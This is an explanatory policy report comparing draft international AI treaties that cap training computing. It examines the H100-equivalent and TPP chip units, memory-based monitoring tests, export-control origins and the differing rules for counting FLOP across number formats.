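# Chip units and computing limits in draft international AI agreements

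## The draft agreements and why they put numbers on computing

Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties and policy plans for binding international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that companies or states will build systems far more capable than people, often called superintelligence, before anyone knows how to control them. Most of the drafts set their main limits as quantities of computing, capping the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to create one AI model. Some also limit how many specialised chips may be kept together without inspection, or how fast a group of chips may calculate. Earlier treaties set similar numerical limits on warheads and ozone-depleting chemicals. No government has adopted any of the AI drafts.

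### Training, chips and operations

An AI model of the kind the drafts target consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The largest models have up to trillions of weights. To train a model, a developer starts with arbitrary weights, has the model attempt a task such as guessing the next word of a text, and scores the attempt. A program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The developer repeats the attempt, scoring and adjustment an enormous number of times, on a large share of all the good text people have ever written.

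The computing consists of arithmetic and is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimated that training the leading models of that time took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers. This later stage is called post-training. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and a single answer takes far less computing than training.

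Reaching totals of this size in a practical amount of time takes many specialised chips. NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator that the drafts usually use as their reference chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the estimate that Aguirre cites. One H100 running at full speed would need about 640 years to do that much computing. Ten thousand of them would need 23 days, or about 47 days at half speed, which is closer to what developers achieve in practice. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so with the usual methods a developer puts them close together in a large data centre and connects them with very fast links.

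It is easy to confuse the number of chips, the speed at which they calculate and the number of operations they have performed by the end. Bath taps are a fair comparison. The chips are the taps, the rate (in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s) is litres per minute, and the total (in FLOP) is the water in the tub when somebody turns the taps off. One tap can fill any tub, given long enough, so a limit on taps does not by itself limit the water. The quantities are related as follows:

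total FLOP = number of chips × top FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of running

Aguirre proposes that developers report to a regulator when total computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP or computing speed exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s. A cluster of about 1,000 H100s runs at 10^18 FLOP/s and would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to perform 10^25 operations.

The exponents make large differences look small. Suppose a developer wants to finish a run in 100 days, with chips at half their top speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 230 H100s, which fit in a modest room. A run of 10^25 takes about 2,300. A run of 10^27 takes about 230,000 and would be among the largest computing projects in the world.

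### Treaty texts and policy plans

Some of the documents are written as treaties, with articles that diplomats could amend directly. Others are essays or white papers that describe what a treaty should contain.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early treaty text. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. It has fourteen articles, including provisions on ratification, withdrawal and six equally authentic languages, and would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it. Parties would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they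 follow safety regulations. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however few operations were used to build them, and the thresholds are meant to make that ban workable.

Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The first phase of this policy plan, which is associated with the campaign group ControlAI, is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Aguirre endorses the plan and describes it as more centralised than *Keep the Future Human*, with all frontier development passing through a single international body.

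*Keep the Future Human*, dated March 5, 2025, is a long essay with policy appendices. Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It proposes that the US government first ask companies to refrain from training runs above 10^27 FLOP, then within about a year require registration of large runs and controls built into chips. The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip manufacturing would then negotiate an international agreement to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Aguirre also wants a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model computes while producing its outputs. Miotti's text has no such cap.

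Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended one of their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It is a list of provisions rather than treaty articles. Government AI safety institutes would audit each model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and states would have to pause a model's development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The paper doesn't specify the amount, leaving both the level and the method of calculation to the institutes. The proposals it reviewed differed widely on where regulation should begin: 10^21 FLOP for Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 for an earlier treaty blueprint by Bilge, 10^24 for Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI.

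*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about enforcement. The white paper, in a version dated September 2, 2025, describes a "Compute Pause Button" whose parts include chips that stop after a licensed number of operations, an international register of chips, and export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues present these as mechanisms that a treaty would need, but do not assume that the political will for a treaty exists.

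Also in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website has a companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft sets up a 15-member Executive Council, with seats reserved for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a new International Superintelligence Agency to run inspections. It caps training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP, and requires runs above 10^22 FLOP to be reported in advance. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. In the annotations, the drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their figures "should still be treated only as guesses".

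MIRI's Technical Governance Team followed in November with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft agreement in its appendix. The draft uses the same numbers as the book's treaty, but its political arrangements are quite different. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, which would decide by unanimous consensus, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI does not expect states to adopt it in one step, and outlines a path that begins with joint commitments, domestic tracking of chips and advance notice of major training runs.

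Work on model agreements has continued since. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, appeared on the law and security site Just Security on November 18, 2026.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Four of them set no number because they study verification methods and leave the threshold to whoever writes the agreement. The other four are *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's essay, the Al Ramiah white paper and the MIRI agreement. The table below adds Miotti's 2023 text, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the treaty that accompanies the book. Its figures for *A Narrow Path* are the ones Koopmanschap and Barten report.

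| Document | Form | Training cap (FLOP) | Monitoring threshold (FLOP) | Limits on chips or rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Treaty text | 10^24 | 10^21 | States report "large concentrations" of chips; no number |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Policy plan | 10^27 | 10^25 | Prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Policy essay | 10^27 | 10^25 | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, reporting above 10^18 |
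| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Policy paper with proposed provisions | None | Yes, but no number | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | White paper | 10^25, as an example | None | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025 | Treaty text | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Treaty text within a report | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

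Two of the labels in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison look doubtful when checked against the original papers. They list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, one that nobody may cross, in the Al Ramiah white paper. The white paper's section on thresholds mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when crossed. That sounds more like a monitoring threshold. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the label may reflect what the group had in mind, but the wording doesn't support it. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's lower thresholds as a licensing regime. Aguirre asks for training runs to be reported and registered, and requires regular permission for the hardware when a cluster can reach 10^18 FLOP/s.

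The columns are also not fully comparable. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Aguirre and the book's treaty use 16-bit operations as their baseline, so 10^24 operations in one text is not quite the same amount of computing as in another. The caps differ by a factor of a thousand because the drafters chose them on different principles. Aguirre set the cap above the computing used to train any model by March 2025, while Scher and colleagues set theirs below that of many models already in use, arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

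### The case for counting computing

The drafters fear capability, and nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet. For a given design, more training computing reliably improves a model's score on well-defined measures, but it is much harder to predict which skills will come with the better score. Aguirre gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text and which turned out to have many abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

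The drafters give two reasons for limiting computing instead of letting developers train what they like and testing the results. First, testing comes late. Once a powerful model exists, there is pressure to use it, and somebody may steal or leak the weights. Second, the tests are not good enough. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that no tester can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise reject tests as the main trigger for a pause, because a test for known dangers does not detect unknown ones.

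Before a large training run begins, the developer has to obtain the chips and decide how long to use them, so the total computing can be estimated in advance with the formula above. The treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on this. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state concerned would send the agency the training code and an estimate of the total. The run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. The same procedure would be hard to apply to capability, which the developer does not know before training.

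The other half of the argument for computing limits is that outsiders can check compliance. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders unnoticed, while advanced chips are scarce physical objects, which Aguirre compares to enriched uranium. Very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors at a few factories could in principle track every new chip to its destination.

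Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified facilities housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Large facilities are easier to find. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant, while one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

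This evidence supports the high caps better than the low ones. A developer would need about 230,000 H100s to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and hiding them would be very difficult. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 230, a cluster far too small for satellites to detect. A treaty with the lower cap therefore has to rely much more on chip registers, inspectors and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, by different reasoning, that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

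Drafters could base thresholds on something other than the number of operations. In the literature that Scholefield and colleagues review, the number of weights in a model roughly tracks its training computing but is harder to monitor, the quality of training data has no standard measure, and model design is hard to quantify. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory traffic and the speed of the links between chips, and found both too complex and variable to serve as a trigger. Counting operations also has precedent in regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above 10^26.

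Aguirre calls computing a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and none of the drafters thinks that operations themselves make a model dangerous. The link between computing and capability is an observed pattern that could weaken, and it shifts as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and admits that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a fixed cap would not stay useful for long.

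Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so the drafts usually provide for revising their thresholds. Miotti's text describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and has the parties meet in Geneva every year to review them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold when capability tests show that a model matches an earlier one with less computing. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise keep raising what a developer can build with 10^24 operations.

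## The H100-equivalent as a common unit for chips

A treaty that simply counted chips would treat very unequal machines alike. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which NVIDIA launched in 2016. Scher and colleagues therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 SXM, the version made for servers, and their draft gives that capacity in two ways. It is 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers (FP16), or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824, where:

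TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

To convert any other chip, an inspector works out its TPP and divides by 15,824.

### What goes into the formula

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate contains a multiplication and an addition, and Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* also counts it as two operations. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so the formula gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

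The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers (FP8), and without a correction this speed would make it count as two chips. Multiplying the speed by 8 instead of 16 removes the advantage. The result is 15,832, within a tenth of a percent of the FP16 score.

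A "non-sparse" rating excludes operations that the chip skips. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zeros when two out of every four weights in a model are zero, and NVIDIA's sparse ratings count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. This doubles the rating, so the H100's brochure lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16 instead of 989. Few developers train large models this way. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) says the method tends to make a model less accurate and requires extra work during training. Qualcomm, which also sells chips, prefers the dense figure as the true measure of the hardware. The difference can easily mislead a buyer or an inspector. For example, NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that is a sparse rating for 4-bit numbers, and the dense rating is half as high.

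### The export-control origin of TPP

Scher and colleagues took TPP from US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined a high processing rate with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links but the same speed on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and legally sold it in China for about a year. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links and made TPP the main test.

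According to the Compute Law Blog, the strictest category now covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The category also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area, is at least 5.92. The density rule makes it harder to avoid the category by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

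This history is useful to treaty drafters because chip makers already calculate TPP for their products, American officials already use it, and Chinese buyers know what it means. The H800 is also a warning that a company will redesign a chip around whatever quantity the regulator measures.

### Converting actual chips

For NVIDIA's B200, which first shipped in late 2024, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 dense TFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 9,000 × 4, or 36,000, which makes it 2.3 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses the same ratio when it values 75,000 B200s at 1.7 times the processing performance of 100,000 H200s. (The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100.)

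Google rates its TPU v6e at 918 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 14,688, or 0.93 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues list 32 of these chips, about 30 H100-equivalents, as an example of a cluster that states would have to declare. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, according to the Reuters article *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, so it counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents.

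The gaming card is harder to convert because its speed depends on the precision of the running total. An RTX 5090 performs 419 dense TFLOP/s on 16-bit inputs if it keeps the total in 16 bits, but only about 210 if it keeps the total in 32 bits. An H100 runs at the same speed either way, so the card is worth 0.42 H100-equivalents with a 16-bit total and 0.21 with a 32-bit total. Developers generally prefer 32 bits for training, because rounding errors otherwise build up. However, the formula refers only to the bit length of the multiply input, so 0.42 seems to fit the draft better.

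| Chip | Dense peak, TFLOP/s | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, FP16 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 80 |
| NVIDIA H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 80 |
| NVIDIA H200, FP8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 141 |
| NVIDIA H20, 8-bit | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 |
| NVIDIA B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 180 |
| NVIDIA GB300, FP8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 288 |
| NVIDIA GB300, FP4 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 288 |
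| Huawei Ascend 910C, FP16 | 752 | 12,032 | 0.76 | 128 |
| Google TPU v6e, 16-bit | 918 | 14,688 | 0.93 | 32 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, FP16 | 419 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 |
| Groq LPU, 8-bit | 750 | 6,000 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The GB300 appears twice because its TPP depends on the number format. Its 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, rather than the usual twice as fast, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a higher TPP at 4 bits. The US rules use the highest TPP in such cases. Scher and colleagues don't specify a format for TPP, and their two definitions of the unit give different values for the GB300, which is 2.5 H100-equivalents by its FP16 speed and 3.8 by its highest TPP.

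It is also unclear whether gaming cards should count at all. US export rules largely exempt them because NVIDIA neither designs nor markets them for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis of enforcement. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, so they include any chip that someone could configure to train or run AI models, and apply their rules based on the computing capacity of the whole cluster.

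The evidence favours including gaming cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as high-end gaming cards in 2025, which is in the same range as the conversions above. It also finds gaming cards three to six times cheaper per unit of theoretical performance. At the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000, one H100-equivalent costs roughly $4,700, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Exempting these cards would leave the cheapest rated computing on the market uncounted.

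### Why the drafters rank speed first

TPP describes how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data, but real chips spend a good deal of time waiting. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* cautions customers that a chip with a high FLOP/s rating may be held back by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. Performance also depends on the links between chips and the quality of the software.

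Scher and colleagues accept that such properties affect training, and mention memory in particular, but consider them less important overall than operations per second. They also have a practical reason to use operations per second, because their training caps are totals of operations. A limit on the speed of unmonitored chips can therefore be converted directly into the time an illegal run would need, while a limit on memory can't. For example, one H100 at its full FP16 rating takes about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

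The ranking is mostly right for large training runs. The developer feeds the model many pieces of text at once, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many multiplications, and arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck. When the model produces an answer, however, it generates text one small piece at a time and has to read its weights again for each piece, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed.

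American officials have recently put more weight on memory than the drafters do. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that eased export review for certain chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. A US tariff text reprinted by Gomsa (2026) also defines the chips it covers by both TPP and bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* reports that the export rule requires independent American laboratories to confirm a chip's TPP and bandwidth, along with its link speed and memory size.

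The conversion does not depend on how the owner uses the chip. An H100 counts as one unit whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model to design pathogens. The unit measures only speed, unlike the ozone treaty's reference substance, CFC-11, which is used to measure the damage other chemicals do.

### A slow chip with a large memory

NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 US export limits. Its TPP is 2,368, or about 0.15 H100-equivalents. But it has 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s. When memory limits speed, as it often does in inference, an H20 can keep up with an H100, even though the H100 counts for almost seven times as much.

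The H200, a milder example, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference than the H100. The two chips contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the Institute for Progress calls the H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100".

The two MIRI texts treat memory differently. The November 2025 agreement adds a memory test to the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. It covers a cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing capacity *or* has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is 16 times the H100's 80 GB. The texts also round the H100's performance differently. The treaty gives 990 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840, while the agreement gives 989 and 15,824. This difference of a tenth of a percent would hardly ever affect how a real cluster is classified.

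By speed alone, someone could keep 106 H20s together without declaring them, with a total of about 10,000 GB of memory. The memory test cuts that number to 13. For H200s, it cuts the number from 15 to 9. The speed-only number is 15 because 16 H200s would slightly exceed the threshold at their 8-bit rating.

Scher and colleagues added the test to prevent illicit distributed training. A developer could evade the speed limit by dividing a training run among many small groups of chips, each below the limit, that exchange results only occasionally over ordinary connections. In the simplest version, every group holds a complete copy of the model, so one group's memory limits the model's size. Training in a common set-up takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a group with 1,280 GB could hold a model of at most 80 billion weights, while the 106 H20s could hold one of more than 600 billion.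 The test makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't slow the arithmetic and a developer can split a model between groups with some loss of efficiency.

The November text needs redrafting. It defines the H100-equivalent as a unit of FLOP per second, then refers to memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". The meaning becomes clear only three sentences later, where the text gives a figure in gigabytes. The text also measures memory capacity but not bandwidth, so it misses part of what makes the H20 and H200 good at inference.

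### A chip with slow links

An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent because NVIDIA reduced its links but left its 16-bit and 8-bit speed unchanged. Links matter in a large run because the chips have to communicate so much, but a discount for slow links would have badly undercounted the H800s that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of them in about two months, and its engineers worked around the slow links with careful programming. Scher and colleagues put that run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times their own cap, and describe the model as near the state of the art in August 2025.

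Links between chips have a much larger effect on inference. The best evidence is an index in Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Epoch AI, November 2026), which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The GB300 and the B300 use the same silicon, but NVIDIA connects GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300. According to Epoch AI, their rated speeds differ by 10%.

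### A chip built for inference

Groq's LPU is a chip for running models, not training them. All of its memory, about 230 megabytes, is on the processor itself and is very fast. Its rating of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 6,000, or 0.38 H100-equivalents.

A rating of 0.38 H100-equivalents is far too high as a measure of what an LPU could contribute to a forbidden training run. Forty-three LPUs exceed 16 H100-equivalents and would have to be declared, but together they have less than 10 GB of memory, enough to train a model of roughly 600 million weights by the usual methods. The largest models have thousands of times as many weights. The rating may well be too low as a measure of how quickly the chip can produce answers, since it is designed around fast memory.

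Even ordinary chips can perform better at inference without any change in their rated peak FLOP/s. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform, which uses one set of chips for the phase that needs mostly memory and another for the phase that needs mostly arithmetic. Both sets spend less time waiting as a result.

Li's index suggests that chips can differ far more in inference capacity than in rated speed. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These are modelled figures for one kind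 of work, and a different mix of tasks would give different ratios.

This also matters for training, because in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model has to produce many attempts at a task, which is inference. A developer who does a lot of reinforcement learning will get more out of a set of GB300s than their H100-equivalents indicate. The drafters' case for putting speed first is weaker for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, the initial large run.

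### Other ways of counting H100-equivalents

Definitions of the H100-equivalent differ, so a count of a country's or company's H100-equivalents depends on whose definition is used. The most widely used alternative, from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, with no adjustment for bit length. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used this method to put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

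The two methods give the same result for most chips, because most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI's sales tables count 215,200 of NVIDIA's older A100s as 67,855 H100-equivalents, or 0.315 each, and TPP gives the same figure. The results differ for chips that run no faster at 8 bits. Google's TPU v4 performs 275 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits, so it counts as 0.28 H100-equivalents under TPP but 0.14 in an 8-bit comparison.

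The GB300's value in H100s also depends on the method. Epoch AI's 8-bit method gives 2.5. In its analysis of prices, Epoch AI uses TPP instead and finds that a GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Epoch AI's sales data puts an H100 at $26,000 and a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, so a GB300 would be worth between 3.4 and 4.4 H100s. That range includes the 4-bit score of 3.8 but not 2.5. A treaty can use only one figure, but Epoch AI's published work implies three, none of them a mistake: a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s when the subject is sales, about 3.8 when it is prices and 25 when it is inference.

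The choice of method would affect the United States and China differently, and the MIRI agreement needs the consent of both. A declared stock of 100,000 GB300s comes to about 253,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 379,000 by highest TPP. The same number of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs comes to 76,000 by either method. Scher and colleagues leave such questions to the agreement's technical body, which may propose changes to the definitions, but either country could veto those changes.

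## Which operations a training limit counts

A training cap limits total computation rather than computing speed, so an inspector needs two rules that the H100-equivalent doesn't supply: how much an operation counts in each number format, and how much of the computation in a model's history to include. The drafts differ on both, so 10^24 FLOP allows far more computing under one text than under another. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" remain.

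### One run in three number formats

Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit floating-point operation. Scher and colleagues have the inspector count operations both in their FP16 equivalent and in whatever format the developer used, then keep the higher figure.

Suppose a training run uses 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the run that produced DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues don't explain how to convert operations to FP16, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and by the same logic a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones and an 8-bit operation equals half of one. In FP32, the converted figure is 6 × 10^24, and the inspector uses it because it is larger than the plain count of 3 × 10^24. In FP16, both figures are 3 × 10^24. In FP8, the converted figure falls to 1.5 × 10^24, so the inspector uses the plain count. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching from 16-bit to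 8-bit numbers, and using 32-bit numbers doubles it.

Miotti's text is clear only for 32-bit floating-point (FP32) operations. Read literally, it excludes 16-bit and 8-bit operations, which would exempt most of the arithmetic in modern training from the limit. An inspector could instead scale these operations by bit length, or ignore the definition and count each one as a full FLOP.

| Format of the run | Scher and colleagues | Miotti, literal | Miotti, scaled by bit length | Miotti, every operation counted |
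|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training V3 in 8-bit floating point (FP8). The model would fall within Miotti's cap of 10^24 operations if the parties weighted each operation by its bit length, but it would be three times the cap if they counted every operation equally.

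Even the MIRI rule needs some clarification. If a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps its running total in 32 bits, the additions could count as 32-bit operations. Half of an "FP16" run would then count double, and the 3 × 10^24 total would become 4.5 × 10^24. Adding the phrase "multiply input" from the TPP formula to the definition of FLOP could prevent this. "Equivalent" could also mean equal chip time. An H100's ordinary 32-bit circuits are about fifteen times slower than its FP16 ones, so each FP32 operation would then count as about fifteen FP16 operations. Few developers train large models entirely in FP32, so this reading would rarely matter.

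*Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, recommends counting every operation the same whatever its precision, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Its count includes integer operations, which Miotti's definition leaves out. Scher and colleagues refer more generally to "mathematical operations".

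An earlier proposal, posted on an online forum, would weight each format by how much it helps the finished model. The suggested weights are 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit and 1.3 for 32-bit, to be adjusted using training runs that differ only in format. These weights are close together, so the example above would count as 3 × 10^24 in FP8 and 3.9 × 10^24 in FP32. This seems the best principle, since the cap is meant to track capability, but someone would have to run the experiments and the parties would have to accept the results. The plain count is nearly as good and much easier to agree on.

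### Counting the arithmetic inside a run

Developers rarely tally operations one by one. They estimate the total from the number of weights and the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) follows the standard practice:

- running a model costs 2 × weights × tokens
- training a model costs 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the formula counts only the weights in use.

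Chips often perform more operations than the formula counts. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the 6 in the formula to 8. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. Scher and colleagues base FLOP on the operations "done", which seems to include them. A run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula would then count as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap.

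An inspector could also multiply the time the chips ran by their speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses both methods. The hardware method is attractive for a treaty because it doesn't require an understanding of the model's design. But if an inspector assumes that the chips ran at their peak speed when they ran at half of it, the count will be twice the true number of operations. The Forum accepts either method, along with any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. Near a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 5% error is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the size of a run that MIRI wants reported.

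### What counts as a training run

Scher and colleagues apply their limits to training runs, meaning any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, mainly its weights, through the gradual adjustment described earlier or any other search or learning. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself.

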